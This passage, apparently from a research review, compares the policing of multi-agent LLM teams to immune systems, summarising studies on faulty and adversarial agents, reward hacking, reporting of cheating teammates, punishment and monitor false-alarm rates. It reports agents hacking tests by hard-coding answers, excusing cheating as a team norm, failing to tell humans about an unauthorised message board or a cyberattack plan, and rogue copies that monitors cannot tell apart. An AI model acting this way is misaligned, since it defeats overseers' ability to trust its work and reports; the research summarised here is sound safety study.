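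The two results are consistent if a team's structure matters less than whether it has a second source of information. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, flat teams gained nearly all of their advantage when the fault was in the last handover of evidence and the receiving agent could still get the evidence another way. For faults at earlier stages, the structures differed by less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the success of their hierarchies to a top agent that sees several answers to the same question. Burgess (2026) argues more generally in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that an agent with only one supplier has given up its independence.

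A second source helps only if the agent knows to use it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, about a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and the share was about three quarters when part of a message was missing.

Agents can also check one another's work. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge what they received and added an inspector to correct messages. In one three-agent programming team, a faulty agent had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. The agent at the top of a hierarchy also needs checking, because in the two systems where they compared the roles, a fault in the agent that assigned the work did more damage than a fault in the agent that did it.

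Without such prompting, agents seem to check very little. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found no case of an agent going back to a source to check a teammate's factual claim. Written rules helped only partly in *Worse Together* (2026), where personal assistants acting for different users did better when their instructions included rules for working together, but still worse than a single coordinator.

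None of these experiments involved a cheater. The faulty agents gained nothing from their errors, and a lost message can't cheat because it isn't a member of the group. A cheater may be harder to tolerate than these faults, because its work can look better than honest work.

### Excluding unreliable members

To exclude a bad member, the others need evidence that it can't fake. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven agents answer maths problems. Four were capable, two were weak, and one was an adversary that always claimed complete confidence. When agents relied on one another's stated confidence, the group's accuracy was 35 to 43 per cent. It was 79 to 80 per cent when each agent scored its neighbours' answers itself and ignored up to three that it rated below its own.

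The capable agents had scored 77 to 81 per cent before any discussion, so the filter mainly stopped the other agents from lowering those scores. The filter also depends on agents recognising a good answer, which is easier in maths than in much other work.

A good reputation can be as misleading as stated confidence. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, coordinators gave more work to a reward-hacking agent because its record looked good.

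### Reporting and punishment

Some models report a teammate's cheating much more often than others. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put three copies of a model in a team with a fourth member that followed a script. Each copy had a programming task with a faulty test that honest code could not pass. In a third of the teams, the scripted member announced that it had made its own faulty test pass by writing in the expected answer. Two Claude models mentioned this in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports to the user, while five other models did so in 0 to 20 per cent. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not have reported the cheating because it never opened the message.

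Telling agents that a human auditor was reading the team's chat made little difference to whether they reported the teammate. Of those told, 31 per cent did so, compared with 29 per cent of the rest.

Training can also make reporting less common. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine copies of one model, rewarding only the team's overall success. At intervals they put the model in situations the training had not covered. In one, agents could take control away from a human committee, and none did. Early in training, every run produced at least one report to an independent inspector, but later at most 7 per cent did. In another, the agents kept refusing when other agents urged them to join a cyberattack, but the share of runs in which anyone told the humans in charge fell from 77 per cent to zero. In a third, which involved a doctored safety report,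 reporting fell and then mostly recovered.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they didn't test this. In a real incident at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Zarov and colleagues note that none of the agents involved alerted a human.

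Punishment worked better than reporting. Zarov and colleagues had copies of the model play a game in which each could keep its tokens or contribute them to the group. Without punishment, the average contribution peaked at 81 per cent of an agent's tokens, fell to 31 per cent as training went on, and recovered only to about 50 per cent. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training.

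Policing can therefore deter AI agents, as it probably deters honeybee workers, but it can't deter body cells. Many of the players contributed little when nothing enforced cooperation, even though they had identical weights, which is further evidence that copies of one model can have conflicting interests. But this evidence comes from one model in a simple game, where contributions are much easier to observe than honesty is in real work.

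### What does not carry over from immunity

Killer T cells can detect some cheater cells by their mutations, but a rogue subagent may have exactly the same weights as the agents monitoring it. In that case, inspecting its weights would not distinguish it from them, because the difference lies in its context and behaviour. An agent that reads a rogue agent's messages may also be influenced by them, whereas a T cell can't catch a mutation by touching a tumour cell.

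The immune system also benefits from variety, and Forrest and colleagues copied this by giving each computer its own detectors. Suppose ten computers have five detectors each. With the figures above, any one set of five misses a random change about 77 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten computers miss the same change is still 77 per cent if they share one set, but only about 8 per cent if all the sets are different.

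Copies of one model are likely to share its faults. In Ozer and colleagues' teams, all 180 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol resorted to reward hacking, while none of the 360 running a Claude model did. Copies can still catch one another's mistakes when only one has gone wrong, as Huang and colleagues' inspector did, but they are much less useful against a fault they all share. Mixing models should help with shared faults, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. In 60 teams that Ozer and colleagues built from different companies' models, 60 to 72 per cent of agents still hacked the test.

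Unlike removing a mutant cell, rejecting an agent's work can teach others to cheat if the work stays visible. About a third of Vaid's agents, for example, hacked a test after seeing hacks that a reviewer had nearly always rejected. Agents can also learn from each other how to excuse cheating. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, 14 per cent of the agents that hacked called it normal practice after a teammate had admitted to hacking, compared with 3 per cent when the teammate said nothing. Some described it as the team's norm.

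Policing a group of agents therefore requires dealing with both a rogue agent and what it has written. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that shared memory makes the damage much harder to undo. But honest behaviour also spreads through what agents write. Among agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78 per cent hacked the test when the scripted teammate was silent, compared with 45 per cent when it described leaving the faulty test unpassed and explaining why.

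### The cost of false alarms

An immune system that attacks too readily harms the body it protects. In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the cells that make insulin. Regulatory T cells restrain such attacks, and some tumours exploit this to protect themselves. Cancer drugs that lift restraints on the immune system often cause it to attack healthy organs too.

Shen and colleagues define a defence's autoimmunity rate as the share of harmless behaviour it blocks. Their typical limit is 1 to 5 per cent, but even a rate in that range can mean many false alarms, because most of what agents do is harmless. If a group takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of the harmful ones would also block 999 harmless actions at a 1 per cent rate, or 4,995 at 5 per cent.

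| Harmless actions blocked | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

At the limits Shen and colleagues suggest, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. People reviewing them all might soon stop paying attention. A second, more careful check on each alarm would help if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

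The harm from a false alarm also depends on how easily the group can replace what it loses. The gut sheds healthy cells every day and makes more, whereas the body barely replaces lost insulin-producing cells. A group of agents can often pause a suspect and resume it later with its history intact, so a mistaken pause does much less harm than killing a healthy cell. Checking may also do little harm to performance. When no agent was faulty, Huang and colleagues' programming team scored 76.8 with both of their measures and 76.2 without them.

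The worst false alarms single out honest members. In Ozer and colleagues' tasks, correct code always failed one test, and only reward hackers passed every test. A group that excluded any agent with a failed test would have removed every honest agent and kept the hackers.
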